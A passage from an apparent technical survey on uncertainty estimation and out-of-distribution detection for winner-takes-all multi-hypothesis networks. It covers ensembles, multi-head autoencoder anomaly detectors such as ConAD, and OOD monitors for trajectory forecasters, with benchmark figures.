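For a deep ensemble, the sum with σₘ² measures ambiguity and the sum with μₘ measures ignorance. Suppose the answer is −1 or +1 with equal probability and the training data are ample. Every member predicts a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the ambiguity is 1 and the ignorance is 0. Two WTA hypotheses that also predict variances have means of −1 and +1 and variances of 0. The total is again 1, but all of it comes from the difference between the means. Someone who read this as ignorance would collect more data, but that would not change the result.

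The optical-flow tests by Ilg and colleagues show how large this built-in disagreement can be. When the networks predicted only the flow, the variance on the same film was 83.3 across eight WTA hypotheses, 9.5 across eight bootstrapped networks and 3.5 across eight snapshots of one network. The WTA variance is higher mostly because the loss rewards disagreement among hypotheses, so it is not evidence that the WTA network had more epistemic uncertainty about the film.

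Ensembles are not guaranteed to look uncertain on unfamiliar inputs either. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested it on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% photographs of house numbers. They measured disagreement as mutual information, which is the total entropy (the entropy of the average prediction) minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but the members did not systematically disagree more about them than about familiar images. Aldomà and colleagues point out that all the members can extrapolate confidently and still be wrong. If they also give the same wrong answer, both total entropy and disagreement are low, so the user gets no warning.

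Mutual information across M members also cannot exceed log M, about 1.61 for five members, however unfamiliar the input is. Likewise, the entropy of K normalised scores cannot exceed log K, and a familiar input already reaches that value when its cells are all equally likely.

Larger models may not help. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports that average mutual information on test data fell as the models grew, for every method and amount of training data tried. It was expected to rise, since a larger model has more ways to fit the same data.

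### What learned features might do

The argument so far concerns guarantees, but a signal can be useful without one. A real network processes an unfamiliar input with features it learned from familiar ones. If few of those features respond, the score heads get little evidence and may give something close to their average output, which would flatten the scores. If features from quite different situations respond together, the hypotheses may scatter. In either case the input would look ambiguous, and the ordinary uncertainty signals would rise without any training for that purpose. This objection is serious because the lookup model above is so unlike anything gradient descent would produce.

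Far from the data, the spread of the hypotheses in common networks would flag an unfamiliar input, but the scores would become more confident. A network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is piecewise linear, so along a straight line leading away from the data its raw outputs eventually become linear in the distance t. Two hypotheses with different slopes then move apart, and their spread V grows roughly as t². The logits, which are the raw values behind the scores, also move apart. If the gap between two logits is 0.1t, a softmax gives scores of 0.73 and 0.27 at t = 10, and 0.993 and 0.007 at t = 50.

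Separate sigmoid scores have a similar problem. Each tends to 0 or 1 if its logit falls or rises without limit, so their total approaches a whole number, which may well be 1. But pixel values have a limited range, and many networks rescale their features between layers. Realistic OOD inputs may never be far enough from the training data for this to matter, so whether it does is largely an empirical question.

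Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity in Motion*, have evidence that supports the objection. They combined three traffic forecasters and altered scenes from nuScenes in several ways:

- They reversed or shuffled the target vehicle's past movements.
- They blanked out half the history of every vehicle.
- They deleted three quarters of the lanes.

They then split the total entropy of the forecasts into the average entropy within each model and the mutual information between models. The entropy within models is more comparable to WTA spread and scores, because it needs only one model. Its median was higher on every kind of altered scene than on the originals. The mutual information separated altered scenes from originals more clearly. Its median on altered scenes was above the upper quartile for the originals, except when the histories were blank.

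A single forecaster may therefore react somewhat to a damaged input. It is uncertain how far this applies to WTA models, because the study does not isolate the effect of the training loss. It also reports distributions of uncertainty rather than an AUROC, and its alterations imitate sensor faults, which can make a scene look nonsensical. On most of the altered scenes, total uncertainty also predicted the size of the error less well.

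New places and weather are harder to detect. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) uses a data set whose test scenes include rain, snow and two cities absent from the training data, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. It compares published uncertainty estimates from two types of forecaster, neither of which it describes as a WTA model. Their AUROCs were all close to chance, at 52.8% and 51.8% for single models and 52.1% and 50.9% for groups of five. A detector added to a forecaster reached 71.0%.

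De Vita and colleagues also trained a mixture density network to predict the second half of a vehicle's recorded past from the first half. Because the true second half was available, they could use the network's negative log-likelihood on it as the warning signal, which gave an AUROC of 51.0%. Over a few seconds, cars in Tel Aviv can evidently move much like cars in Moscow. Poor detection matters less if the forecasts are still good in the new city, but a user who needs to know that the city is new would learn almost nothing from these signals.

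### Signals that mix ambiguity with ignorance

The objection holds even if spread and scores do not measure ignorance itself, as long as estimates of ambiguity rise with ignorance, and they often do. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested twelve methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The methods are supposed to estimate ambiguity and ignorance separately, but the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for all twelve. Some correlation is genuine, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

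One benchmark tested OOD detection on images with artificial corruptions that reduced accuracy by 27%. The researchers tried several ways of turning each method's predictions into one number and kept the best, which was often not the disagreement measure that theory recommends for detecting ignorance. Aldomà and colleagues note that measures of ambiguity did better in that benchmark, which is encouraging for using WTA outputs to detect OOD inputs.

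The benchmark includes no WTA model, but it does include shallow ensembles, in which several output heads share one network and every head learns from every example. They ranked second of eighteen methods at detecting the corrupted images, ahead of deep ensembles and behind only a detector trained on corruptions of the same severity. Sharing most of the network is therefore no great obstacle to OOD detection. If WTA heads do worse, the likely reason is their loss, which trains them to disagree. A head that predicted the network's own loss, similar to the predicted-error heads in segmentation, ranked eighth.

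In other cases, a model does separate ambiguity from ignorance. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned from one group of patients and then made forecasts for another. Its estimates of ignorance were 1.21 to 1.47 times as high for the new group, depending on the quantity forecast, while its estimates of ambiguity were 0.98 to 1.09 times as high. The separation worked as intended, so the ambiguity estimates alone would have given hardly any sign that the patients were different.

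Even when an ambiguity signal rises on unfamiliar inputs, it also rises on familiar ambiguous ones. Suppose 1% of a car's inputs are OOD, 20% of the familiar ones are ambiguous, and the signal is equally high for both groups and low for everything else. Its AUROC is 90%, which seems good, but about 95% of the high readings come from familiar inputs. A car that braked at every high reading would therefore brake at ordinary junctions.

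## Detecting anomalies with winner-takes-all autoencoders

The surest warning would be the model's actual error, but the user of an ordinary predictor can't compute it, because the true answer is not yet known. Autoencoders are an exception, because their task is to reproduce their own input. An encoder compresses an image into a short code, a decoder rebuilds the image from that code, and the user can compare the result with the original at once. The usual anomaly score is the reconstruction error,

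s(x) = ‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖²

Anomaly detection is OOD detection in which the training data are normal examples, such as faultless machine parts. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) sets out the assumption behind using autoencoders for this task. A model trained mostly on normal data learns its patterns, so it should reconstruct normal inputs well and abnormal ones badly.

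If the decoder has several heads, the anomaly score can be the error of the best reconstruction. This is the oracle error, which a model that forecasts a pedestrian's next position cannot compute when it runs, because that position has not been observed yet.

### How a blurred reconstruction hides a defect

The code is too short to record every detail, so many different images share nearly the same code, which makes the decoder's task ambiguous. Suppose the code records that a metal surface has a fine grain, but not where each line runs, so each pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). The best single reconstruction is then an even grey of 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 at every normal pixel. A stain of that same grey has an error of 0, so it is scored as more normal than the metal around it.

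Two WTA heads at 0 and 1 reverse this, giving normal pixels an error of 0 and the stain an error of 0.25. A third head would have nothing left to learn, and if it happened to settle at 0.5, the stain's error would fall to 0 and it would again go undetected.

Nguyen and colleagues saw this kind of blur on real metal surfaces, and their detector ConAD (consistency-based anomaly detection) uses several heads to avoid it. It is built on a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Training works as follows:

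1. The encoder turns a normal image into a code, and each head predicts a bell curve for every pixel, with its own mean and variance.
2. The WTA rule picks a winner separately at each pixel, using the likelihood of the true value.
3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real training images from generated ones. The generated images include reconstructions by individual heads, the combination of the winning pixels, and images decoded from random codes.
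4. The autoencoder also trains to fool the discriminator, which puts pressure on losing heads to produce realistic images.

The third step addresses the surplus hypotheses that the WTA loss does not penalise. The discriminator also receives the distances between the generated images in a batch. Because real images differ a lot from each other, the discriminator could easily recognise a set of near-identical hypotheses as fake, so the heads have to stay diverse.

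The discriminator is used only during training. The anomaly score for a new image is the negative log-likelihood of each pixel under its best head, summed over all pixels.

ConAD's score ignores how common each kind of normal image is. This would be a flaw in a forecast, but it can help in anomaly detection because the score does not penalize normal images for being rare. A mixture density network with well-separated components adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the score of an image that belongs to a component of weight 0.01, even if the image fits that component perfectly. A part with no defects would then look suspicious just because it is rare.

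### Photographs and metal surfaces

The first test used CIFAR-10. Each of the ten classes served as the normal class once, with 4,500 training images, and the detector then had to separate 1,000 new images of that class from 9,000 images of the other nine. These are the mean AUROCs, in per cent:

| Method | 1 head | 2 heads | 4 heads | 8 heads | 16 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture density network | 61.0 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
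| Plain WTA | 61.0 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 62.0 |
| Mixture with discriminator | 61.7 | 61.6 | 62.1 | 62.3 | 61.4 |
| ConAD | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 65.9 |

(With one head, the first two methods are the same ordinary variational autoencoder, and the last two are that autoencoder with a discriminator.)

Three classes account for 85% of the net gain of ConAD with eight heads over the ordinary autoencoder. AUROC rose from 46.7% to 65.2% for automobiles, from 46.7% to 66.0% for trucks and from 51.2% to 66.2% for horses, but fell for birds, deer and ships. The average for plain WTA with sixteen heads also combines gains and losses, such as a ten-point rise for automobiles and an eight-point fall for deer.

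An AUROC below 50% means that the anomalies tended to have lower errors than the normal images. One likely reason is that smooth images are easy to reconstruct, whatever they show. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues measured this effect in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), using a variational autoencoder trained on sharp photographs. Its squared error on heavily blurred photographs was about one ninth of its error on sharp ones, and its mean AUROC for detecting blur was 13%. An autoencoder trained on cars may likewise have a lower error on an airplane in an empty sky than on another car.

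The second test was closer to a real use. Nguyen and colleagues trained on 5,408 images of faultless metal surfaces and looked for scratches, dents and changes of texture in 346 defective ones. A small scratch affects few pixels, so their main score added up only the worst 10% of pixels. They also published results for all pixels and for the worst 1% (AUROC in per cent):

| Pixels counted | 1 head | WTA, 2 | WTA, 4 | WTA, 8 | ConAD, 2 | ConAD, 4 | ConAD, 8 |
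|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.5 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| Worst 10% | 94.2 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 94.6 | 98.5 | 97.7 | 96.5 |
| Worst 1% | 97.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.7 |

The choice of which pixels to count matters more than the number of heads. Counting only the worst 1% of pixels raised the ordinary autoencoder's AUROC by 18 points, and using two WTA heads then added only 1.3 points. The extra heads still helped under all three rules, so WTA training seems to improve this kind of detector, provided there are few heads.

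### Why more heads can hurt

On the metal surfaces, increasing the number of plain WTA heads from four to eight removed nearly all of the gain under the main score. Nguyen and colleagues explain this with an extreme case. With 255 heads, each head could output an image of one constant grey level. Choosing the nearest head at every pixel would then reproduce almost any greyscale image nearly perfectly. The WTA loss would be close to zero, but the detector would be useless because it would reproduce scratches too.

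A milder version of the problem occurs with far fewer heads. Eight heads that output constant, evenly spaced brightness values can reconstruct every pixel to within one sixteenth of the brightness range. This works even if the heads encode nothing about metal, because the winner is chosen by comparing their outputs with the input itself. Choosing one of eight heads takes three bits of information per pixel, so for a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, 3,072 bits reach the reconstruction without passing through the code. An autoencoder can detect anomalies only because its code limits what it can reconstruct, and choosing a winner for each pixel loosens that limit.

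In other words, adding a head can only lower the best reconstruction error if the existing heads stay as they are, and it does so for defective images as well as normal ones. A detector needs a gap between the two errors. Zhang, Feng and Yang (2026), in *Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection*, give a formula for this. If both kinds of error follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, and their means are n for normal images and a for abnormal ones, then

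AUROC = Φ((a − n) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Extra capacity helps if it lowers n more than a, as long as σ stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues' own detector is not a WTA model, but it shows the same trade-off on medical scans. Its decoder uses a mask that stops it from copying the features of neighbouring patches. When they removed the mask, the mean error on normal scans fell from 0.088 to 0.074, but the error on abnormal scans fell further, from 0.119 to 0.096, and the AUROC dropped from 87.7% to 84.1%. Someone who had only normal scans would have judged the change an improvement and kept it.

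Nguyen and colleagues point out that the weight ε of the relaxed WTA loss cannot be tuned properly without enough examples of anomalies, and the same is true of the number of heads, K. Eight heads were best for ConAD on CIFAR-10 but worst on metal under two of the three scoring rules, and a user would have had no test anomalies to learn this from.

### How much WTA training contributes

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement over the ordinary autoencoder depends on combining multiple WTA heads with a discriminator. Eight heads without a discriminator gain 0.9 points and a discriminator with one head gains 0.7, while the two together gain 6.1. The 0.7 figure may be too high, because the class-by-class results for that model average only 61.0%.

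The published ablation also lists ConAD without the WTA loss at 61.8%, the same as the relaxed WTA loss with no discriminator, so this variant appears to lack two parts of the method. The eight-component mixture with a discriminator, at 62.3%, is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that WTA training matters once a discriminator keeps the heads realistic. But ConAD's discriminator also pushes the heads apart, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test it without that pressure, so the diversity may come partly from the discriminator.

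On the metal surfaces, by contrast, the gain comes from WTA training, and the discriminator mainly limits the drop in performance from using too many heads. Under the main score, two plain WTA heads raised the AUROC by 3.8 points, and the discriminator added another 0.5. With one or four heads, the discriminator made the result slightly worse. It helped most with eight heads, adding 1.9 points and reducing the standard deviation between runs from 3.3 to 0.2.

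### Where the benchmarks stand now

ConAD's 67.1% was 3.9 points above the best earlier result in its comparison, but newer methods score much higher. Park, Seo and Kim (2025), in *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks*, reached 99.3% on CIFAR-10 with one class as normal. Their detector trains a second network to reproduce the summary that DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, gives of each normal image. It treats an image as anomalous when the two networks' outputs differ. Much of the progress comes from the pretrained features, since even a simple nearest-neighbour method that uses such features scores 97.7% in their comparison. But DINOv2's training data already included many cars and horses, so this is an easier problem than recognising something absent from all of the system's training data.

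Reconstruction has advanced much less without pretrained features. The best detector of Yamaç and colleagues reaches 71.7% on CIFAR-10, and they selected its training checkpoints using validation data that included anomalies. Good features alone are also not enough to make reconstruction work well. When Park, Seo and Kim treated five CIFAR-10 classes as normal, a decoder that rebuilds DINOv2 features scored 71.0%, while comparing the image summaries gave 97.7%.

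Reconstruction still works well for industrial defects, where the fault is usually a small patch on an otherwise familiar object. The detector of Zhang and colleagues scores 99.7% on MVTec-AD, a standard collection of 15 kinds of products and materials, with a single model for all of them. Like one of ConAD's variants, it counts only the worst 1% of positions. It reaches only 87.6% on medical scans, which leaves much room for improvement.

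### What later detectors kept

A few detectors have kept the best-hypothesis error, with modest results. *Anomaly Detection in Particulate Matter Sensor using Hypothesis Pruning Generative Adversarial Network* (Park, Park and Kim, 2019) combined WTA losses with a discriminator to find faulty air-quality sensors. In its comparison of existing methods, ConAD had an AUROC of 92.5%, and GANomaly, which makes only one reconstruction, had 93.4%. Adding several hypotheses to GANomaly lowered its AUROC to 91.7% with both of the sensor's measurements but raised it slightly with either one alone. The test set had only about 50 normal days and 73 abnormal ones, so differences this small may be due to chance.

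Lee and Park (2021), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Multiple-Hypothesis Autoencoder*, dropped the discriminator and used three decoders. All three learn from every image, so the winner matters only at test time and the model is closer to an ordinary ensemble than to a winner-takes-all model. With the handwritten digit 1 as the normal class, its AUROC was 99.80%, but a plain autoencoder already reached 99.78% on this easy task, which left almost no room for improvement.

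Research on surveillance video developed the idea furthest. Flaborea, Collorone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Multimodal Motion Conditioned Diffusion Model for Skeleton-based Video Anomaly Detection* that a fixed number of heads can represent only a fixed number of normal behaviours. Their detector, MoCoDAD, replaces the heads with a diffusion model that generates many possible continuations of a person's movement. The anomaly score is the distance between the real continuation and the nearest generated one.

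On average, this minimum was a better summary of the errors than the mean or the median. It improved with more samples, up to about 50, whereas extra heads had harmed the metal detector. A plausible reason is that MoCoDAD compares whole movements, so it can't combine pieces of different samples into a match, as pixel-wise winners can. Flaborea and colleagues also tried a measure of diversity, the mean error divided by the smallest, but it was little better than chance. The generated movements were about as varied after normal behaviour as after abnormal, so the detector also needed the person's actual movement.

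MoCoDAD scored 68.3% on UBnormal, a set of synthetic surveillance scenes. In *STEP*, Micorek, Koziński and Possegger (2026) criticise it for relying on error, because a network trained on normal behaviour may also predict abnormal behaviour well. Their method learns which movements are probable in the training data and scores each observed movement by how improbable it is, without generating hypotheses. It scores 90.1% on UBnormal.

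## Adding a detector or a second source of uncertainty

A traffic forecaster's error can't serve as an immediate warning, as an autoencoder's can, so the warning must come from another source, such as the network's internal features, other networks trained for the same task, an extra output, or the traffic observed a few seconds later. Researchers have tried all of these, but mostly on forecasters trained without a WTA loss or with a loss they don't specify.

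### Density in feature space

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, attached two small modules to a trained forecaster. Its encoder turns each road user and the surroundings within 50 metres into a vector h of 128 numbers, and its decoder uses these vectors to predict five paths per road user. The OOD detector works as follows:

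1. Train the forecaster, then freeze its weights.
2. Run the training scenes through the encoder and collect the vectors.
3. Fit a mixture of six bell curves, q(h), to these vectors.
4. For a new scene, compute −log q(h). A high value means that few training scenes had similar features.

The other module is a small network that predicts the forecast's error from h. The error is the average distance of the five paths from the true path, weighted by their probabilities. Together the modules add 0.14 milliseconds to each forecast, about 5%.

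The test used the Shifts data set. Its training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather, while 9,939 of its 36,804 test scenes contain rain or snow or come from new cities. The table compares several signals from the same forecaster. The retention area measures how well a signal ranks the errors when the most uncertain scenes are discarded first, as in the sparsification test for optical flow. A lower area is better. A random order gives 0.536 and a perfect one gives 0.190.

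| Signal | AUROC for OOD scenes | Retention area |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under the predicted mixture | 50.3% | 0.244 |
| Average confidence of the paths | 54.6% | 0.440 |
| Gaussian process on the features | 52.6% | 0.265 |
| Predicted error | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Feature density | 56.8% | 0.440 |

Feature density is the best detector here, but it is not much better than chance. Ranking forecasts by predicted error achieves 88% of the possible improvement over a random ranking, but the predicted error barely detects unfamiliar scenes. It ranked forecasts about as well on unfamiliar scenes as on familiar ones, with retention areas of 44% and 43% of a random ranking's, respectively. The predicted error would therefore be more useful than feature density for a planner that has to identify bad forecasts rather than new cities.

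Detection is weak partly because this forecaster has no camera images. Its inputs are positions, speeds and a map of the lanes, so rain can affect them only through the way people drive. The encoder can also discard anything that doesn't help the forecast, and two scenes with the same h get the same density however much they differ. Wiederer and colleagues chose the number of bell curves by detection performance on validation data that included OOD scenes, which is another advantage a user might not have.

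The forecaster was trained with the full mixture likelihood rather than a WTA loss, so the result is only suggestive for WTA models. The loss does seem to matter. When Wiederer and colleagues fixed all predicted variances at one during training, feature density rose 2.5 points to 59.3%. That gain is larger than feature density's lead over the next best signal in the table. A WTA loss could make the features better or worse for detection.

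### The gradient of a forecast of the past

De Vita and colleagues reached 71.0% on the same test scenes with a detector that uses the encoder from Wiederer and colleagues, so this result is also only suggestive. The detector builds on their network that forecasts the second half of a vehicle's recorded past, whose loss was barely better than chance as a warning signal. Instead of the loss itself, they use the length of its gradient with respect to the input of the network's last layer as the OOD score.

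The gradient can contain more information than the loss. For a single bell curve with standard deviation σ and an error of z standard deviations, the loss is ½z² + log σ, up to a constant, and its slope with respect to the predicted position is z/σ. A forecast with σ = 1 metre that is off by 1 metre has a loss of 0.5 and a slope of 1. A forecast with σ = 0.1 metres that is off by 0.24 metres has the same loss but a slope of about 24. The gradient is therefore especially large for forecasts that were both confident and wrong.

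The choice of layer affected the AUROC, which was 60.2% for the gradient with respect to the encoder's output and 58.7% for the gradient with respect to all the weights.

De Vita and colleagues also made OOD data from Argoverse by removing certain vehicles from the training set and testing on them. The AUROC was 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for vehicles that exceeded the median top speed. A rule based only on the vehicle's speed would presumably do better on the last group. They used HiVT as the forecaster but do not state its training loss.

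On Argoverse, unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern on Shifts. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training did not converge after they removed so much data. Whatever the cause, a user without OOD examples would not know whether a large or a small gradient indicates an unfamiliar scene.

### Matching hypotheses across models

Disagreement between several complete WTA models could indicate out-of-distribution inputs, as it does in deep ensembles, because each model as a whole learns from all the data. But this disagreement is hard to measure. If one model outputs −1 and +1 and another outputs +1 and −1, comparing them head by head gives a variance of 1 for each head, although the two sets of outputs are identical.

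Pairing each hypothesis with its nearest counterpart solves this case, but not one where the models assign different numbers of hypotheses to the same manoeuvres. Suppose one model has two straight paths with scores of 0.3 each and one turning path with 0.4, while another has one straight path with 0.6 and two turning paths with 0.2 each. A one-to-one matching has to pair a straight path with a turn, although both models give a total of 0.6 to going straight and 0.4 to turning. The earth mover's distance can split one path's probability among several others, so it would be close to zero here.

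But WTA training can also get stuck in different arrangements of the hypotheses. In the earlier example, where the answers 0, 4 and 10 are equally likely, one model may settle on hypotheses at 2 and 10 and another on 0 and 7. Even with correct scores, the earth mover's distance between the two models' predictions is 3.3. More data would not reduce it, so this disagreement does not indicate a lack of knowledge.

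Both models have a weighted mean of 4.67, the true mean, because averaging the cell means with the correct cell probabilities always gives the overall mean. The variance of the weighted means across models therefore doesn't depend on how each model arranged its cells, and computing it doesn't require matching hypotheses between models. However, it misses any disagreement that leaves the mean unchanged, such as when one model predicts −1 and +1 with equal weights and another predicts −3 and +3 with equal weights.

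*Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) forecasts pedestrian motion with an ensemble of networks and measures epistemic uncertainty by the variance of their predicted means. Each network predicts a single mean and variance, so the networks aren't WTA models and there are no hypotheses to match between them.

Distelzweig and colleagues compare whole densities instead. They fit a Gaussian mixture to the end points of each forecaster's paths, draw the same number of samples from each mixture, and use them to compute the mutual information. This also avoids matching, and this measure rose most clearly on their altered nuScenes scenes. But it does not show how far apart the forecasts are. For two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, it is already close to its maximum of log 2 when their centres are half a metre apart, and moving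 them 50 metres apart adds almost nothing.

On the unaltered scenes, the error of the best path correlated more strongly with the average entropy within the forecasters (0.36), which reflects ambiguity, than with the mutual information (0.28), which reflects disagreement between them. The study does not specify the losses used to train the three forecasters, so its results are only suggestive for WTA models.

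*Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) combines Wayformer and MTR, which normally train with a WTA loss, with a smaller model, AutoBot. It takes a confidence-weighted average of their predictions. This can improve forecasts in rare situations, but the average doesn't show how much the models disagreed.

### Evidence for each path

An evidential model tries to express ignorance in a single pass through one network. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* replaces the usual mode probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. The network outputs a positive number αₖ for each of the K paths. With S as their total,

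probability of path k = αₖ / S

uncertainty = K / S

A model that predicts three paths might output α = (6, 3, 1) for one input and (60, 30, 10) for another. Both give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a planner that used only the probabilities would treat the inputs alike. The totals are 10 and 100, which makes the uncertainty 0.3 for the first input and 0.03 for the second. The standard deviation of the first path's probability is 0.15 for the first input and 0.05 for the second. The total is meant to work like a number of observations, so an unfamiliar scene should get a low total.

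In the published tests, the probabilities were very well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.00 on Argoverse 1, compared with 0.04 for plain HiVT. The evidential model also predicts an uncertainty for each position. With both outputs, it takes 5.6 milliseconds per prediction, about a ninth of the time the sampling methods needed. However, adding the Dirichlet did not improve the ranking of errors. On Argoverse 2, the retention area (lower is better) was 1.09 with evidential positions alone and 1.16 with the Dirichlet as well. There was no OOD test, and it is unclear from the work whether the paths were trained with a WTA loss, so the results are only indirect evidence about WTA models.

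The main objection is that the loss does not make the total count anything. Let yₖ be 1 for the path that matches the truth and 0 for the others, and write pₖ for αₖ/S. The main part of the loss is

Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)² + Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1)

If the probabilities stay fixed, raising S always lowers this loss. A second term, weighted by λ, penalises evidence for paths that turned out to be wrong, and only this penalty keeps the total finite.

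Suppose two paths are equally likely and the training data are unlimited. The best values are then equal, α = (a, a), and with a flat Dirichlet as the penalty's reference point, a minimises

1 / (2(2a + 1)) + λ(log a − 1 + 1/a)

(The constant squared error is left out.) With λ = 0.1, the minimum is at a = 2.8 and the uncertainty is 0.36. With λ = 0.01, the minimum is at a = 25 and the uncertainty is 0.04. So the uncertainty depends on the penalty's weight, even though there is nothing left to learn. If one path always wins instead, its evidence is never wrong, so the total grows without limit and the uncertainty goes to 0. An ideal model's total therefore reflects ambiguity for familiar inputs.

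Real networks may, however, stop well short of this optimum. Evidence builds up over many gradient steps, so it may grow larger where examples are plentiful. The evidential model offers some support for this, since its uncertainty was lower in regions with many examples on a two-dimensional map of its features. Its uncertainty also helped to choose training data. Adding the most uncertain quarter of the data to a random half gave an average error of 2.77 metres, compared with 2.92 for adding a random quarter and 2.87 for training on everything. This support is limited because rare scenes are often ambiguous as well, and none of the data was out-of-distribution.

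Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, apply evidential learning to a small set of internal variables instead of the paths. This divides the uncertainty between a vehicle's past behaviour, the road and the other road users. From this, an engineer could see what was unusual about a scene. They report better results than earlier methods on real driving data. As Distelzweig and colleagues point out, though, the approach depends on choosing among fixed paths, whereas WTA training moves the paths.

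### What a guaranteed false-alarm rate covers

All these signals need a threshold above which the car treats a scene as unfamiliar. Conformal prediction sets one from familiar data alone. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, apply it to the spread of an ensemble's predictions, measured as the largest variance in any direction:

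1. Compute the signal for N familiar examples that the networks did not train on.
2. Sort the N values and use the one at position k as the threshold.
3. Raise an alarm when the signal for a new input exceeds the threshold.

If a new familiar input comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its value is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places when ranked with theirs. With N = 100 and k = 97, it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 4 of 101, so the false-alarm rate, averaged over possible calibration sets, is at most 4.0%. The rate for a single set of 100 examples varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points.

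The guarantee holds for any signal, even a random number. A detector using random numbers would flag 4% of familiar inputs and 4% of OOD ones. A signal that was always lower on OOD inputs would have the same guarantee but might catch none of them. Calibration sets the detection threshold but doesn't change how the signal ranks the inputs, so it cannot improve the AUROC.

The share of OOD inputs that a detector catches has to be measured experimentally. Contreras and colleagues used an ensemble of ten very small networks that each made one prediction of a pedestrian's next position, so these were not WTA models. In the OOD cases, a pedestrian suddenly ran at the car as fast as possible. The detector caught this behaviour 91.3% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. After an alarm, the car planned for every position that the pedestrian could reach at top speed. It avoided all collisions,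 while a car that relied only on the ensemble's forecasts hit the pedestrian in the OOD cases.

In a second test, more relevant to hypothesis spread, Contreras and colleagues applied the detector to Trajectron++, a generative forecaster with several modes, apparently using the spread between those modes as the signal. The detector caught 211 of 230 staged cases (91.7%) but also flagged 869 of 6,230 normal pedestrians (13.9%). The calibrated false-alarm rate of about 4% applied to each time step, but a single alarm anywhere along a path was enough to flag the pedestrian.

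The spread rose less than it did with the ten small networks. Contreras and colleagues suggest that this is because the loss of Trajectron++ encourages its modes to diverge, as a WTA loss also does. Trajectron++ is not a WTA model, so the test is only suggestive, but it shows that some anomalies can still be detected when training itself spreads out the modes. The case was favourable, however, because a sprinting pedestrian covers more ground, which may spread out the predictions whether or not the behaviour is unfamiliar.

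### Errors that arrive a few seconds late

A forecaster can compute its true error once the road users have moved. For a WTA model, this could be the oracle error, which the multi-head anomaly detectors use. But some familiar scenes are also hard to predict. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that errors on familiar data switch between a low and a high level. The high level accounted for 6% to 42% of the errors, depending on the forecaster and the data set, so a single large error is poor evidence of an unfamiliar scene.

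Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, therefore look at how errors follow one another. They divide the stream of errors into blocks and measure the distance D between each block's pairs of consecutive errors and the pairs seen on familiar data. A running total W then accumulates the evidence:

W ← max(0, W + D − ζ)

The detector raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. For example, with ζ = 0.2 and b = 1, familiar blocks with D = 0.1 leave W at zero, while blocks with D = 0.5 trigger an alarm at the fourth block.

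Guo and Su studied OOD detection using the errors of two forecasters, GRIP++ and FQA. The error-based detector's AUROC was 93% on motorway data, 89% on nuScenes and 84% on ApolloScape, which contains chaotic city traffic. A mixture fitted to features reached 74%, 69% and 62%, but the comparison favours the error-based detector because it uses the observed outcome. When it caught 95% of the OOD cases, its false-alarm rates were still 24%, 31% and 39%. An error averaged over a five-second forecast is also complete only after five seconds, so this kind of detector can warn that the last forecast was poor but not that the next one is wrong. The paper doesn't state the forecasters' training losses, so the figures are only suggestive for WTA models.

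Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025), in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, also track reliability over time, using MTR, a forecaster normally trained with a WTA loss. Their system combines an OOD detector with an estimator of the forecaster's reliability over a recent window, so that the planner can respond. The planner multiplies the collision cost of each predicted path by that path's score, so a confident wrong score directly affects how the car drives. They tested the system in three simulated scenarios, which is too few to estimate how often it would catch unfamiliar traffic.

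### The choice of shift

Detection figures from different studies are hard to compare because each study defines "unfamiliar" differently. The gradient detector, for example, reached 71.0% on new cities and weather but 96.1% on imminent collisions at a simulated junction, which look much less like ordinary driving.

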